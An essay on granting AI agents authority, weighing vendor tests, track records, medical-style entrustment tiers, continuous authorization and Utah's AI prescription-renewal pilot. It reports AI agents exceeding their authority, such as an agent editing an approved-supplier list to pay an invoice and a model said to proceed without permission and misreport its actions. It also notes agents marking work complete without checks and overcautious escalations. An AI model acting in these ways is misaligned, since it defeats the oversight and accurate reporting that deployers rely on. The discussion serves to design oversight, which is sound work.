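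Clustering can sometimes hurt the company. If the agent saves a wrong account number in a supplier's record, it can carry out every later step correctly and still send each payment to the wrong place. A test that starts every step from correct records would not reveal this problem. The company needs the success rate for whole jobs, and a vendor that quotes 99% should be able to explain what it counted.

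### Accuracy and authority

An agent can get the correct result by doing something it was not authorized to do. Suppose an invoice is stuck because the supplier is not on the approved list. The accounts agent finds that its login lets it edit the list, so it adds the supplier and pays the invoice. If the supplier is genuine and the amount is correct, a test that compares payments with invoices will count the payment as a success.

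OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 for complex work with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, in the tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

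Yet the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' account of the interview, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is difficult because a missing permission is itself an obstacle. A customer who compared the new model with its predecessor only on task completion might well have chosen the new one. The press reports give no failure rates, so they don't show how large the decline was.

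People who favour testing can fairly claim this episode as a success, because OpenAI found the problem by testing for it before any customer used the model. Testers can measure whether an agent pays the right amount, whether it asks before exceeding its authority, and whether it reports its actions truthfully. The case for trusting an agent on its tests is much stronger if the tests cover all three.

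The customer would still have to write its own tests for its $5,000 ceiling and list of suppliers, because OpenAI can only test whether a model respects limits in general. It would also have to trust OpenAI, which set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The verdict is easier to believe here because it went against OpenAI's commercial interest. Accepting a favourable verdict from the same process would require more trust in OpenAI.

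### How people respond to a stated accuracy

People act on accuracy figures, whether or not the figures are reliable. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, did an early study of this, using a simple prediction model instead of an agent. They recruited 1,994 people online and asked each of them to predict, for forty real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Everyone saw the same forty predictions from the model. After twenty dates, each participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

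Before the summary, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in how often participants' final answers agreed with the model's, and for 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer after first disagreeing. After the summary, those shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%, though the effect was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

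Two further experiments varied the accuracy people observed. In one, with 757 new participants, people still trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60% if it had got all of its first twenty predictions right, but not if it had got only 55% right. In the other, with another 1,042 participants, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy. Stated accuracy also kept some influence, even when observed accuracy was 55%, perhaps because Yin and colleagues had widened the gap between the stated figures, to 50% and 90%.

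People who were told a model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% didn't trust it less afterwards. On average they agreed with it slightly more, which is odd if they had taken the stated accuracy as a promise. Yin and colleagues' best explanation is that participants compared the model's accuracy with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. But when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored only 55%, trust didn't rise even among people who had done worse than the model.

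In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave the same task to 1,224 people and also showed them how confident the model was in each prediction. Stated accuracy still mattered, but after the summary, observed accuracy mattered much more. People switched to the model's answers more often when it had got 95% right than when it had got 55% right, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The difference between stated accuracies of 90% and 60% was 0.19 standard deviations. The comparison is a little unfair because the observed figures were further apart, and Rechkemmer and Yin call the study exploratory. It broadly supports the earlier result, but the two studies share an author and the second is not an exact replication.

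Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may be irrational to rely so heavily on what they have seen, and a defender of testing would agree. In the 2019 experiments, the stated accuracy figures came from 500 cases, and the summary covered twenty. A model that is right 90% of the time will get sixteen or fewer out of twenty about one time in eight, so a participant who was told 90% and saw 80% had only weak evidence against the stated figure. But the larger sample deserves more weight only if it resembles the work at hand, and twenty of the company's own invoices may be a better guide than 500 from another industry.

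The participants in both studies were laypeople who had little to lose, worked with the model only briefly, and didn't give it any power to act. They also received their summary without having to ask for it. A later study of chat assistants, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), found that people relied more on helpful assistants than on unhelpful ones (67% of the time against 21%) only when they received feedback on the answers. A company that lets an agent pay invoices has only the vendor's figure until it produces that feedback itself by checking a sample of the payments.

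## The case for making an agent earn trust

The case for earned trust is that a company should find out how an agent does its job before giving it much power. By checking a sample of the agent's payments, the company learns how this agent, in this configuration, handles invoices from the company's own suppliers. The evidence would come from the job itself, so nobody would have to argue about whether a test resembles it. It could also cover conduct that tests often leave out, such as whether the agent asks before adding a supplier to the approved list. Early mistakes should cost little, since somebody would catch most of them before any money left the company.

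### Evidence first or trust by default

Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about the related question of whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing what the speaker says. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), thought so. He held that people believe testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, and that their confidence should vary with that experience. A hundred cases with one exception justify fairly strong confidence, while a hundred against fifty leave the matter doubtful. He thought experience had also taught people that most witnesses remember fairly well, lean towards honesty and feel ashamed when caught in a lie, which is why they can be believed.

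Elizabeth Fricker is one of his modern successors. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and others hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Otherwise a reader could be justified in believing a random blogger just because nothing in the post looked wrong. Knowing that people tend to tell the truth isn't enough either, because a friend may be reliable about music and unreliable about politics.

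Under this strict standard, the company with the accounts agent needs an independent reason to believe a vendor's statement that its product is 98% accurate, because that statement is testimony. The company also needs an independent reason to believe the agent's own message that it has paid an invoice correctly.

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), compared trust in testimony with perception. People rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought they could rely on other people's word in much the same way until they had a reason to doubt it. According to *T. Reid's argument*, a teaching page that quotes him, he reasoned that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would grow with experience, yet children, who have the least experience, believe the most. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes the tendency to believe others as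 unlimited in children and something people learn to resist as they grow up.

Each side has an example that is awkward for the other. Reid's side can point to a traveller in a foreign city who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She seems justified in believing his answer, although she knows almost nothing about him. In an example that favours Fricker's side, aliens drop a notebook that says, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

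An AI agent resembles both the helpful stranger and the notebook in some ways. Its developers trained it on human writing and usually tried to make its answers true and useful, so its reports are much more accurate than random guesses. A company that had a person confirm everything the agent reported before believing it might as well do the work itself. These are reasons to trust the agent somewhat from the start.

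However, Reid's default depends on the claim that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. An agent's honesty, if it has any, comes from training, which differs between products and can change with an update. A supervisor also loses some of the signs that people use to judge each other. Hume listed hesitation and excessive insistence as grounds for suspicion, but an agent may report a wrong account number in the same even tone as a right one.

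The company is also deciding whether to make a payment, which it may not be able to get back if its belief turns out to be false. And it can collect evidence far more easily than the traveller can, because it can keep a record of every payment the agent prepares, while she can't look up the last 400 sets of directions the stranger gave. So Fricker's standard seems better for payments. According to the encyclopedia, Fricker also makes an exception for young children, who may believe their parents before they could have checked anything. A company has to make an exception for a new agent too, if the agent is ever to start, but it can choose a small one.

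### Credentials and track records

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

He treated credentials as a kind of agreement among established experts, because a degree or professional accreditation reflects their judgement that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. A layperson can therefore use a credential to help assess someone with no visible record, provided the people who awarded it were competent.

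Extra endorsements can add less than they seem to. Suppose that expert X believes a claim, H, and expert Y agrees. In Goldman's analysis, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable their agreement is if H is true than if H is false:

strength of X and Y together = [P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

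If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose the accounts agent approves 95% of genuine invoices and 5% of forged ones. Its approval is then 19 times as probable for a genuine invoice as for a forgery. A second agent that approves whatever the first one approves leaves that figure at 19. Approval from an equally accurate bookkeeper, whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, raises it to 361. By the same reasoning, five vendors that all quote one benchmark have given the company one piece of evidence.

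The interests of whoever pays for a test may also affect its result. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have funded the more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with a vendor's tests of its own product.

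Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence, but someone who can't answer the questions in a field doesn't seem able to judge an expert's past answers either. His solution is that a question can become easy to answer later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. If someone keeps giving answers that others can't work out in advance and that later prove right, a layperson can reasonably infer that the person knows something about the subject.

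Many of an accounts agent's decisions can be checked only later. A bookkeeper may not be able to tell today whether a supplier's new account number is genuine, but if it isn't, the real supplier will complain that it hasn't been paid. Other mistakes may never come to light. A supplier that receives the same payment twice may keep quiet, and the duplicate will stay on the agent's record as a success.

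Goldman admits that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that philosophers should give up on the problem. The company is better placed than a juror because it employs people who know what a correct payment looks like and controls the system that keeps the record.

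His argument also makes credentials depend on track records. Once some experts have proved themselves, their opinions of other experts carry weight, and the people they train plausibly have similar knowledge. So a credential can stand in for a record, but it should trace back to people who had one. A new AI agent from a developer whose earlier agents did well in the same work has a little of this inherited credibility, though less than a trainee has if the developer has changed the model in ways outsiders can't inspect.

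### How trainee doctors earn trust

Hospitals also have a cold start problem, since a trainee can't become a competent surgeon without operating on patients. Medical educators distinguish three kinds of trust that a supervisor may have in a trainee. Presumptive trust is based on diplomas, institutions and references, before the two have worked together. Initial trust is based on first impressions, which can affect what the supervisor notices later. Grounded trust is based on prolonged experience of the trainee's work, and a supervisor should have it before letting the trainee work alone.

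The trainee moves towards that permission in steps:

- watching someone else carry out the activity;
- doing it with a supervisor in the room;
- doing it with a supervisor who can arrive within minutes;
- doing it with no supervisor at hand, and reporting afterwards, on the same day or the next;
- supervising more junior trainees.

The steps apply to one activity at a time. A trainee might look after healthy newborns alone and still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure. For the accounts agent, paying a familiar supplier, adding a new one and recovering a duplicate payment would be separate activities, and a good record in the first would not carry over to the others.

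Supervisors look for conscientiousness, honesty and a willingness to ask for help, as well as skill. *Making prospective entrustment decisions*, an interview study of 23 American medical teachers who sit on committees that make these decisions, found that they based their judgements on whether trainees knew their limits and sought help. Most also described a presumption of trust. Even people with a formal duty to weigh evidence about trainees seem to start from something like Reid's default, although this small interview study shows how they explain their decisions, which may differ from how they make them.

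Patients usually know nothing about a trainee's record. Brian, Holzhausen and colleagues, in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, consider how entrustment decisions help to justify the trust patients give trainees from the start. If these decisions do help, a patient can trust an unfamiliar trainee partly because a supervisor has already watched that trainee work. The same is probably true of a pharmacist in an unfamiliar town. Much of the trust people place in a professional role depends on the professional having already earned someone else's trust.

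### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a similar system for AI agents and write down the conditions for moving up. Both work for Pheo, a company in this business. Their agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. On the accounts agent's skill of paying invoices, the four tiers would work roughly like this:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What people do |
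|---|---|---|
| Observe only (Pre-L0) | Study how staff handle invoices, and produce nothing | Guide what it learns |
| Sandbox (L0) | Draft payments in isolation | Review every draft before it takes effect |
| Draft (L1) | Prepare real payments | Approve each one before money leaves |
| Autonomous (L2) | Pay invoices alone, under continuous monitoring | Step in only for exceptions |

The agent can't promote itself. To leave the observation tier, it needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. After that, promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, which the company calculates over a window, meaning a fixed number of consecutive outputs:

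correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in the window.

The agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- its correction rate is at or below a fixed limit;
- a set share of its outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the company has a validated automatic scorer;
- a person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

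The system demotes a skill without a human decision when its correction rate rises above a separate threshold, or when the work looks too unlike what the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet the conditions for promotion again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense here, because a needless demotion adds some reviewing time, while a delayed one could let through a series of bad payments.

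Corrections also change how the agent works. The system stores each one and retrieves it when a similar case comes up, which can alter the agent's behaviour within hours without changing the underlying model. If enough corrections accumulate, the company can use them to retrain the model. The agent therefore learns from supervision, as a trainee does, and the agent in the latest window differs slightly from the one in earlier windows.

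Suppose the company uses windows of 100 payments, sets a correction-rate limit of 3%, and has no automatic scorer. In its first four windows at one tier, the agent has correction rates of 9%, 6%, 4% and 2%. It can't qualify in the first three, because each rate is above the limit and there is no window three places earlier to compare with. In the fourth, its rate is below both the limit and the first window's rate. The agent has now met both numerical conditions after 400 payments, or about a month's work, and it moves up when a person signs.

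An agent can meet a limit of 3% corrections over 100 payments by luck. If its mistakes were unrelated, an agent whose payments need correction 4% of the time in the long run would still meet that limit in about 43% of sets of 100 payments. The limit alone is clearly a weak filter, though how many clean cases a company should want before it relies on a record is a larger question.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, but it measured the quality of an agent's output and didn't test the promotion rule. For each comparison, one language model answered between 40 and 60 prompts drawn from a body of professional material, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as grounding in approved sources and practicality. The average was 0.717 when the answering model could only look up the material, and 0.957 after the system had turned the material into explicit guidance on the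 professional's method and style. On a new topic, the average fell slightly to 0.930, but the score for practical next steps fell to 0.770. A change of technique raised that score to 0.905.

The drop illustrates why monitoring should continue after a promotion, since a good average can hide a problem in one area. But a model produced the scores before any person had reviewed the answers, and the pilot has no confidence intervals or significance tests. Nobody moved agents up or down a tier to test whether the promoted ones then did better work. The case for the promotion rule therefore rests on its logic.

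### When the reviewer stops looking

A correction rate of 2% may mean that the agent has become good at its job, or that the bookkeeper has stopped reading the invoices. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness, which they call automation complacency, and cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey on how people monitor automated systems. It is a problem for any scheme of this kind, because an improving agent gives the reviewer less to find. Someone who has approved 150 correct payments in a row may not check the next one carefully, and if she misses an error, the agent's record improves.

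Coding work provides some evidence that checks lapse. In *Soei* (2026), Khan and Kumar K S of Intel analysed logs from 45 sessions in which one developer used one coding agent product. They estimate that 23.4% (range 17.1% to 35.7%) of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of 322 items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 58% had no check between the edit and the mark. These figures may not apply to other teams, and the logs would miss any testing done outside the agent.

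Weber and Taneja's answer is to measure the reviewer's attention as well as the agent's work, with periodic planted errors. The company could change the account number on ten correct payments before they reach the bookkeeper, with a block on all ten so that no money can leave. If she catches five, she is probably missing about half of the real errors too. A correction rate of 2% would then suggest a true error rate of about 4%:

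estimated error rate = correction rate ÷ share of planted errors caught.

That is above the 3% limit, so the agent should stay at its current level. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, and they must be about as hard to spot as real ones. A bookkeeper who knows about the planted errors may read more carefully, but that is not a problem if the planting continues for as long as she reviews.

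This is a good answer for the tiers in which a person sees every payment, but it works less well in the autonomous tier, where people step in only for exceptions. Nobody corrects a wrong payment that nobody reads, so the correction rate can fall to zero on the day the agent starts to act alone, whatever the quality of its work. Automatic demotion would then rarely trigger. The company would have to keep having someone read a random sample of completed payments, and calculate the rate from those.

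Khan and Kumar K S propose a scheme that also has levels an agent can gain and automatically lose, but its conditions include how often an independent check followed the agent's last change. Under such a condition, a reviewer's silence doesn't count as success. However, their prototype detects only that a check took place, not whether the work passed.

The correction rate can also discourage an agent from asking for help, a habit that medical supervisors value. Suppose the agent stops at an odd invoice and asks the bookkeeper what to do. If she logs her answer as a correction, the agent looks worse than if it had guessed and happened to be right. A company that wants an agent to ask for help should record its questions separately from corrections and note whether they were sensible.

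### Probation without an end

The promotion rule has a simpler flaw. It requires an agent's correction rate to have fallen, and the rate of an agent that never needs correction can't fall below zero. A perfect agent would therefore stay on probation permanently, while the agent with rates of 9%, 6%, 4% and 2% qualifies after 400 payments.

Good but imperfect agents can get stuck as well. If the first agent stays at 2%, it still qualifies after 500 payments and after 600, because the rates three windows earlier were 6% and 4%. After 700 payments, the earlier rate is also 2%, so the agent no longer qualifies. A supervisor who waited that long to sign would have missed the chance, although the agent's work was no worse. Weber and Taneja also don't say whether the count restarts at each tier. If it does, an agent that enters the draft tier at 2% has to get below 2% to leave it.

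The condition makes more sense for the agent they have in mind, which is learning one professional's way of working and should need fewer corrections as it learns. For an agent that is good at paying invoices from the start, the condition measures nothing the company needs to know. A simple fix would be to drop the condition and require the agent to stay at or below the limit for three windows in a row. The perfect agent would then qualify after 300 payments, and the improving one after 600 if it stayed at 2%. Luck would also matter less, since an agent with a long-run rate of 4% would pass three given windows about 8% of the time.

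A more general objection, which applies even to a repaired rule, is that probation takes a lot of staff time and may never finish. If a bookkeeper takes three minutes to review a payment, 400 payments take her 20 hours, and during that time the company gets little of the saving it wanted. The problem is worse for rare work. An office that receives ten foreign-currency invoices a month would need more than three years to collect 400, and the agent's configuration would almost certainly change before then. Probation also carries risk, since some mistakes will get past the reviewer and may harm suppliers who had no say in the arrangement.

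Supervisors have reasons to prolong an agent's trial period. A manager who gives the agent more authority may be blamed if it makes a bad payment, and probably won't get much credit for the hours it saves. Medicine has had this problem with trainee doctors. Their supervision has increased in recent decades, partly from fear of litigation, and some educators now worry that trainees get too little experience of full responsibility before they practise alone. Supervisors also disagree widely about when a trainee is ready for a given procedure.

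The best reply is to fix the criteria before the agent starts. The company would write down the activity, the size of the window, the limit and the name of the person who signs. It should also set a deadline, which the Digital Apprentice lacks. Once the agent has met the numerical conditions, the supervisor would have two weeks to authorise the promotion or explain in writing why not. Fixed criteria also restrain an impatient company, because somebody would have to change the limit openly to promote an agent whose rate had settled at 4%.

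Probation can be long even when the criteria are fixed. Khan and Kumar K S suggest that before coding agents run sessions that build on each other's work, at least 95% of the items they mark as complete should be backed by a check. In their own logs, the figure was 42.2%. An agent that far below the standard might stay on probation for a long time, but its deployer would know why and could decide whether to improve the agent or give the work back to a person. For the ten foreign invoices a month, giving the work back may be sensible from the start.

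Criteria for promotion also don't determine how much power an agent should gain when it is promoted. In the Digital Apprentice, the accounts agent goes straight from needing approval for every payment to paying invoices of up to $5,000 alone. The tiers include no intermediate stage like that of a trainee who acts with a supervisor a few minutes away. For example, the agent could pay invoices under $200 by itself for a period, and the bookkeeper could read them all the next morning.

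## The combined view, in which the role sets a limit and the record decides how much is used

An accounts agent that may pay up to $200 by itself, in a job with a $5,000 limit, works under two limits at once. People who hold the combined view think that is how it should be, and that choosing between the role and the record is a mistake. The role sets the authority ceiling, and evidence about this particular agent sets its effective authority. For a single spending limit, the rule is:

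effective limit = the smaller of the role's ceiling and the limit the evidence supports.

A company might set a ceiling of $5,000 on the payments an agent in a given role can make. If the evidence supports payments of only up to $200, the agent's limit is $200. If the evidence later supports $20,000, the limit rises only to $5,000, because the company has reasons for its ceiling that a good record doesn't remove. For example, it may want two people to check any large payment, however reliable the first one is.

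Combining role and record addresses some of the weaknesses of relying on either alone. An agent with no fear of dismissal may use every power it inherits, so the company starts it with fewer powers than the role allows. The company may wrongly trust an agent with large payments because it handled small ones well, but the role's limit caps how much the company can lose.

### From evidence to current authority

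Shajari has worked out the view in detail. He calls his scheme assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, and it recalculates an agent's authority when something relevant changes. It works roughly like this:

1. The deployer declares the authority ceiling.
2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results and monitoring data, and sets aside any that is no longer valid or doesn't apply to present conditions.
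3. The remaining evidence supports claims, for example that the agent handles invoices from familiar suppliers correctly.
4. The deployer's policy converts those claims into effective authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. Just before an action takes effect, a checkpoint confirms that the agent's approval for it is still current.

The filter in step 2 is the most original part. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

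Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose a bookkeeper has reviewed 400 of the accounts agent's payments, all in dollars, and corrected 2% of them. The company then buys a German firm whose suppliers bill in euros. The 2% figure is still accurate, so it remains valid, but it doesn't apply to the German invoices. The agent could go on paying American suppliers and return to drafting payments for the German ones, although nothing about the agent has changed. Shajari's own example is a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about the market. A severe disruption could break those assumptions, and the agent might then need human approval for each trade until conditions recovered.

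An agent may also get approval for an action well before the action happens, and its authority can change in between. Shajari gives each version of an agent's effective authority a number, called an epoch. In his example, an agent receives approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before it reaches the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treated queued orders as settled would still send this one. Shajari's checkpoint refuses it because the approval belongs to epoch 41, and the order would need a complete new approval under epoch 42. The policy has not changed, but it now produces a different result because the evidence is different. The same problem arises when a company approves payments on Friday and sends them on Monday.

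Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The software blocked anything it had no explicit rule to allow, cut the agent's authority when the evidence weakened, restored it later and refused orders with outdated approvals. Tests like these can show that a program follows its rules, but not that an agent under those rules does less harm than one with fixed permissions. Shajari says that his study covers one domain and is no general guarantee against harmful behaviour. The checkpoint also depends on the system detecting that conditions have changed. If it received no information about the German firm, it would keep applying the old record to the new invoices.

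The scheme also leaves the hardest judgement to the deployer, whose policy in step 4 must state how much authority 400 payments with 2% corrections can justify. One company might allow $200 and another $2,000, and both would be using the scheme correctly. Much of the older disagreement returns when the policy is written, because someone who favours testing would let the vendor's test results support a claim, while someone who favours track records would accept only payments that a bookkeeper had checked.

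### Fitting authority to the task

A policy can take account of the task as well as the agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make this a central part of their framework for how people and AI agents should hand work to one another. They count reputation among the foundations of good delegation and want the trust placed in an agent to match its real capabilities. But they also argue that the right amount of oversight depends on what the agent is doing.

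Two characteristics of a task are especially useful for setting limits: how easily the result can be verified and whether the action can be reversed. A program can check a mathematical proof, so the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it calls for a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Making a financial trade or deleting a database needs tighter control than drafting an email, because somebody can throw the draft away. By this reasoning, the same track record could qualify the accounts agent to prepare payments of any size but send only small ones. The framework is a proposal meant to guide future protocols, and a company would still have to decide where to set the $200 limit.

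Tomašev and colleagues also consider agents that delegate to other agents. An agent that needs help might use a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, an outside agent it already trusts or one it has never worked with, and these options differ in cost and in how confident the agent can be in the helper. A company would want to limit the helper too. If the accounts agent asks another agent to read a supplier's contract, the helper needs access to the contract but not the power to pay. CapScope, an earlier system that Shajari describes, sets a limit for the whole task, gives each agent specific powers within it and checks every tool request against the powers of the agent that made it. Shajari points out that CapScope doesn't determine how those powers should change when the evidence behind them stops applying.

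Shajari cites the World Economic Forum's ACAP work, which separates what an agent can do from what a particular deployment authorises it to do. After a model update, the accounts agent might be able to negotiate discounts with suppliers, but its deployer may not be ready to answer for the deals it makes. Under this approach, the agent has no authority to negotiate until the deployer grants it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

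Utah has been running an arrangement much like this with patients. Doctronic, a company that makes an AI health assistant, may use its system to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI checks the old prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

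The ceiling is a list of about 190 drugs, which the AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Beneath that ceiling, the agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it |
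| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Phase 2, the AI acts alone, but a physician still reads everything it has done. The Digital Apprentice has no intermediate step like this.

Sources differ on the threshold for leaving phase 1. Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, whereas the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients across all drugs. The state later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately after 250 of its prescriptions, and the office must approve the move. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs for women's health. If the groups follow those classes, moving the full list out of phase 1 would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

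The AI had not yet acted alone a year after the signing. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, reports that a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The agreement's first term ended that month, and any extension requires a decision by the state.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, who had learned of the pilot only after it began, asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and added that the AI would have to show it was consistently safe before phase 2. The state's main defence of the pilot was therefore the AI's low effective authority,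 which is a fair defence for as long as phase 1 lasts.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a recommendation counts as sound when either physician accepted it. This method somewhat favors the AI, because second physicians reviewed only recommendations that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

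It isn't obvious whether 91% agreement is good enough. Legion Health, another company in Utah's programme, has to reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first standard allows at most four disagreements, while 91% agreement would produce about 22. But slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board report that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, another physician in the AI's place might fail Legion's test too. Legion has its own list of drugs, on which physicians may agree more readily. Still, a regulator that uses agreement as evidence needs to know how often competent physicians agree before it sets a required rate.

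Reviewers also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations to a physician overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. In Shajari's terms, the state should ask whether the 91% figure still applies after such a change, since a less cautious AI might recommend renewals that the old one would have sent to a physician. The state seems aware that companies have an incentive to escalate less. The office requires them to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing from fewer escalations. But a company that pays physicians to take over cases presumably still saves money when it needs them less often.

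The ceiling has helped guard against manipulation, which the record can miss. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, records no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also mentions an outside security test that found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. A record built from ordinary patients contains few such attempts. The ban on controlled substances doesn't rely on that record, and the state says hard stops in the software enforce the ban.

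Utah's pilot is good evidence that a regulator can keep an AI system's authority well below its limit for a year, even when the company is eager to expand. The system hasn't yet received greater authority, so the pilot doesn't show whether it would use it well.

The amount of evidence Utah requires also varies with the risk. A newer pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% a month. Fewer early checks seem reasonable when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. But Utah chose 100 and 250, and another state could justify different numbers.

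### Three hard cases

The combined view handles the accounts agent well because the company can start small, gather its own evidence and correct its mistakes cheaply. Three other situations are harder. One is a job that requires full power from the first day, another is a clean record earned at a different organisation, and the last is a ceiling that somebody has set too high. The other views would decide them roughly as follows:

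| Case | Trust based on the role | Trust based on expected accuracy | Trust based on the track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power needed at once | Grant it, as for any new holder of the job | Grant it if the agent passes realistic drills | Withhold it until the agent has worked under supervision in real emergencies |
| A record from elsewhere | Ignore it, since the job is what counts | Treat it like a test result | Begin a new record, perhaps with a shorter probation |
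| A ceiling set too high | Grant all of it until somebody corrects the role | Grant as much as the tests support, even if they missed the dangerous cases | Start low and rise towards the mistaken ceiling |

Suppose a company wants an agent to defend its payment system at night. The agent has no record in the job, so a strict version of the combined view would give it almost no authority. But thieves might break in on its first night, and an agent allowed to stop only $200 of theft would be nearly useless. Supporters of the view could count drill results as evidence and grant the agent full authority. That may be the right decision, but it would rest entirely on the agent's expected accuracy.

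In this case, it would be better to base the agent's permissions on whether an action can be undone. The company could let the agent freeze every payment immediately, since a manager can lift the freeze in the morning, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. A needless freeze would annoy suppliers and cost some money, but the company would survive it.

In some emergencies, even an agent's first action can do harm. If it sends a town's only free ambulance to one caller, another caller can't have it. Whoever deploys that agent has to compare the harm it might do with the harm of waiting for a human dispatcher, and can't get that comparison from the role's limit or an empty record. Utah has so far avoided the problem by keeping emergency and acute care out of its pilots. The office becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes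 harder to undo. This rule is sensible where a physician is available, but less convincing where the alternative to the AI is no help at all.

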